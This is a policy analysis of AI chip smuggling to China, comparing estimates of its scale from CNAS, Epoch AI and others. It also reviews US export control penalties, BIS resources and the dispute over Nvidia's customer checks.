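The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) simulates two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy in bulk from server makers and send part of each order on to China. CNAS ran the simulation with many random values for unknowns such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. It also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

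The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China illegally since April, when the United States restricted the H20. The total covers about three months and is based on prices in China, which include the smugglers' markup. It is equivalent to about 24,000 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

In October 2026, US officials believed that the total had passed 115,000 chips, according to Engadget's summary of Bloomberg reporting. The number seems to have come from construction plans, because operators in western China were building dozens of data centers that could together hold 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors. It is unclear how the officials concluded that at least that many chips had already arrived, and they gave no upper limit.

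Epoch AI, a research group, made the most detailed estimate, averaging the results of two methods. It measured smuggling in H100-equivalents, so one B200 counts as more than two H100s. Its median estimate through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about 466,000 actual chips, and it is 90 percent confident that the total lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

The first method estimates how many chips were diverted from lawful trade. The researchers added up the cases alleged in indictments and the press, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, arriving at about 530,000.

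The second method, which borrows from the CNAS model, multiplies the number of vendors inside China by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a vendor. This gave about 700,000 chips. The inputs are very uncertain. For 2024, the researchers assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, so the total sold through vendors could be anywhere from fewer than 8,000 to 1.8 million.

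| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Financial Times | April–July 2025 | Over $1 billion | None given |
| US officials | To autumn 2026 | Over 115,000 chips | None given |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

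The three research estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, built on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's two methods share some cases. Epoch AI's combined lower limit of 290,000 is higher than that of either method (180,000 and 230,000) because it averaged the two results, not because it had further evidence.

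Two cases also make up 89 percent of the alleged total on Epoch AI's list. The Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for about 111,000. The Megaspeed figure comes from the roughly 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's first count, which Nvidia says it later found in warehouses. If Nvidia is right, the list's total falls to about 171,000. Epoch AI's median estimate would fall by less than 111,000, because Epoch AI already allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips reached China.

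Customs data offer a partial check that does not depend on vendors or indictments. For 2024 and 2025 together, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A smuggler has good reason to mislabel the goods when they leave Malaysia but less reason to do so when they arrive, because selling these chips is not illegal in China. If the missing $3.2 billion all went on servers with eight H100s, at the $281,000 that Greg Lui allegedly paid for each, it would have bought:

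$3,200,000,000 ÷ $281,000 × 8 ≈ 91,000 chips

Some of the gap may come from ordinary errors in trade statistics, and some of the servers may have held no AI chips. But a figure of 91,000 chips through one country is compatible with the larger estimates.

### A small share of sales, a large share of China's computing power

Epoch AI's median is only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but it is roughly a third of China's. The share is somewhat higher for Nvidia alone. The company said it had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025, as Epoch AI notes. Compared with those sales, the estimate for smuggled chips is:

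466,000 ÷ 7,000,000 ≈ 6.7 percent

The true share is slightly lower, because the smuggled total covers two more months and includes some older A100s. Sellers could therefore judge the buyer correctly for more than 90% of their sales and still supply a large part of China's computing power.

The smuggling estimates leave out chips that Chinese users got lawfully and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Before the April 2025 restriction, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s. BIS approved roughly 879,000 chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026. If the sellers delivered all of them, the chips would add more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

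Some claims about China's access to chips combine these channels. In May 2026 the short seller Culper Research alleged that China still accounted for more than 20 percent of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. Culper profits if Nvidia's shares fall. The figure also includes sales through Southeast Asian intermediaries, some of which may have been renting out chips lawfully, so it is not an estimate of smuggling.

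### Why the cases do not give a detection rate

The detection rate is the share of smuggled chips that have been found. It cannot be calculated from the known cases alone, because the total number smuggled cannot be counted. If investigators and reporters have correctly identified 100,000 smuggled chips, the total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 1 million at a rate of 10 percent.

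Epoch AI had to assume a rate, and it chose a median of about 25 percent, influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the range as 10 to 80 percent in one place and 10 to 60 percent in another. Dividing the known cases by Epoch AI's total would mostly give back this assumed rate.

The known cases are not a fair sample either. When investigators catch a repeat offender, they can often trace the earlier shipments, so long-running schemes are probably overrepresented. A careful smuggler who moved 200 chips once may never appear in any list. A rise in cases could mean more smuggling or better enforcement. Even a reliable detection rate would be weak evidence of how well sellers screen customers, because it would leave out the orders they refused.

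### What the law allows

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the main penalties. For each violation, BIS can impose a civil penalty of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also bar a company from exporting. BIS generally does not have to prove intent for a civil penalty, but some violations, such as those of General Prohibition 10, require knowledge. A willful violation is a crime that carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors can add charges under other laws, such as those against smuggling and money laundering.

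The civil maximum is severe for a business with thin margins. Suppose a server maker has a suspicious order for $100 million and would earn 10 percent on it. BIS could fine it up to $200 million, twice the order's value, so the expected penalty exceeds the $10 million profit once the chance of a fine that large passes 5 percent. For a chip designer that keeps 70 percent of the price, the chance would have to pass 35 percent for the fine alone to deter it. Both also have to consider bad publicity and the risk of losing export rights.

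### Who has paid

So far the government has mostly pursued the alleged smugglers. In a joint statement with Commerce, the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants charged in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling under the current Trump administration. If that count includes the five American cases described above, they account for 15 of the defendants, 14 people and one company, Hao Global. One of the 14, Brian Raymond, sold chips, but as an alleged participant in the scheme. The departments also said that Commerce has increased monetary penalties eighteenfold compared with the Biden administration, but they gave no dollar amounts for either period, and the claim covers all export control cases.

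Companies that sell other technology have received large penalties. Cadence, a California company that makes software and hardware for designing chips, admitted selling through an alias to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. BIS (2025) imposed a civil penalty of $95 million over sales worth about $45 million. Cadence also agreed to plead guilty and pay nearly $118 million in criminal penalties, but the agencies credited part of each payment against the other, so the total was just over $140 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*.

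Cadence's failures resemble those in the AI chip cases. The university and the supposed customer shared staff, and Cadence employees installed equipment on the university's campus. The company's export control officer had warned colleagues on the day the university was added to the Entity List. Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive". Employees in China hid the real customer from the compliance staff, and some earned commissions on the sales. The Cadence case comes closest to a large penalty for not knowing a customer, but some of the company's employees did know who the customer was.

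Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, paid about $252 million in February 2026 for shipping machines to South Korea for assembly and then, without a license, to a Chinese company on the Entity List. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum, and the second-highest in BIS's history, according to BIS (2026). The company also had to agree to several audits of its compliance program. Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a misunderstanding of the regulations. No customer had deceived the company about where the machines were going, so it needed better legal advice rather than better screening.

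Two German companies paid less. Bosch agreed to a $36 million penalty over $72 million in sales to Huawei (Morales, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*, 2026). The engineering firm Exyte paid $1.5 million after disclosing its own violations (Mondaq, *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*, 2026).

| Company | Settled | Paid | Value of the sales | Paid as a multiple of the value |
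|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 2025 | Over $140 million | $45 million | 3.1 |
| Applied Materials | 2026 | $252 million | $126 million | 2.0 |
| Bosch | 2026 | $36 million | $72 million | 0.5 |
| Exyte | 2026 | $1.5 million | $2.85 million | 0.5 |

A penalty of half the value would be $50 million on the $100 million order in the earlier calculation, which is less than the chip designer's $70 million profit. The fine alone would not deter the chip designer, even if it were certain to be fined.

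In the clearest case of a penalty tied to a weak compliance program, Lambda Research, an American company that makes optical design software, paid only $2 million in October 2026 for supplying customers that included Huawei's Japanese subsidiary. The violations were the transactions themselves, but according to Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026), BIS treated the lack of written export procedures, trained staff and a designated compliance employee as aggravating factors.

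No comparable case against a seller of AI chips has become public. BIS has announced no settlement with TSMC, whose possible billion-dollar penalty concerned chips it made for a customer, not a failure to check who bought finished servers. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, though the company received a second subpoena from the Securities and Exchange Commission in April 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). The Justice Department has also subpoenaed Nvidia. A person familiar with the matter told NPR that investigators do not view the company as a target (KIOS, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*).

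This could still change, because export cases are slow. BIS settled with Cadence more than four years after the last violation, and with Applied Materials more than three years after its last shipment. On that schedule, penalties for sales in 2024 and 2025 would come in about 2028 or 2029. The knowledge standard may matter more than the delay. A server maker that accepted a forged lease can say its customer deceived it, which Cadence and Applied Materials could not.

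### BIS's staff and budget

Private screening works better if companies expect someone to check it. CNAS called BIS under-resourced in June 2025, when the agency's total budget was $191 million. Its enforcement budget was about $55 million and had fallen in real terms, even though BIS had taken on the chip controls and much wider restrictions on Russia. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made more than twice that amount from three reported cases.

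The White House asked for $313 million for fiscal 2026, an increase of $122 million. Gerut reports that Congress approved an additional $44 million to fight illicit technology exports, including money for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. For fiscal 2027 the administration has requested $450 million, more than twice the 2025 budget, and 1,077 positions, which would double the export control workforce. Even if Congress approves the request, new investigators will need time to learn the work.

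Helping companies comply also takes staff. Government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank. That combination is hardest on small resellers.

CNAS proposed paying whistleblowers a share of the resulting penalties as a cheaper way to find violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission already pays 10 to 30 percent. The idea seems promising for chips because informants helped expose both the Texas network and the Singapore fraud without any known reward. In April 2025, senators introduced a bill to create such a program.

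More money would not have solved every problem. Complaining about the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 13, 2026, that the government already had "all the authorities that we need" and only had to use them, according to Stratford's *Bessent faults Lutnick for not cracking down on firm*. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Treasury Secretary questions whether Nvidia knowingly sold AI GPUs* notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly delayed the listing because he feared worsening trade tensions with China. Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on December 17, and the committee has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

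### The dispute over Nvidia's checks

In 2025 Jensen Huang said publicly that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In a letter to Nvidia on June 1, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited Bloomberg reports of such statements from May 17 and November 20, 2025. By May 17, Singapore had already charged three men with lying to server makers. The Justice Department announced the arrests in the Janford case on November 20. Charges are not convictions, but they usually rest on some evidence, so Huang's claim was already hard to defend as a general statement.

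Warren sent the letter to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and to the chair of the board's audit committee. She asked about a review after the Supermicro indictment. She also asked whether anyone independent had evaluated Nvidia's export compliance, and which records the committee had seen to support the "no evidence" claim. She pointed out that Nvidia still listed Supermicro as a partner. Warren argued that Nvidia "may need to" investigate red flags, which fairly summarizes BIS's guidance, but she did not accuse the company of breaking the law. Nvidia does not seem to have published a reply.

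Maruccia reports that Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo has also defended the company's checks by arguing that data centers are so large and complex that smuggling for them is "extremely difficult and risky". Nvidia has said that Huawei's progress means Chinese buyers do not need to smuggle its chips. But Epoch AI found that smuggled chips can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which suggests that buyers can use them and cannot easily replace them.

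Bessent borrowed a term from banking when he asked, "did Nvidia know their client?" He called some customers "obviously pass-through shell companies" but was more careful about Nvidia's responsibility, saying that the company did not have robust controls if the reports were true. That does not quite follow, since a reasonable check can fail against deception as elaborate as that alleged in the Supermicro case. The criticism is stronger for Megaspeed, because hardware kept arriving after Nvidia had blocked the company.

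Huang changed position at the Senate hearing on December 3, 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it," he said. He said the smuggling occurred far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer", and that Nvidia had complied with all export control laws, The Korea Times reports. Asked about the 2025 statements, he said Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and investors, but he maintained that the statements were truthful, according to Engadget.

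In his opening statement, Huang said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer that "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". He also said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*). The second claim is true, since Nvidia cannot search a warehouse or subpoena a bank. The first concerns only what Nvidia believed, while the EAR defines knowledge more broadly, so Huang's statement could be accurate even if Nvidia ignored red flags.

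It is also unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for noticing them. Huang described a global team that evaluates sales and looks for red flags. Lawmakers who questioned Huang and Teter in private said Huang had portrayed Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter had told them he was not in charge of it. If the chief executive and the general counsel disagreed about this, an employee with doubts about a large customer may not have known whom to tell.
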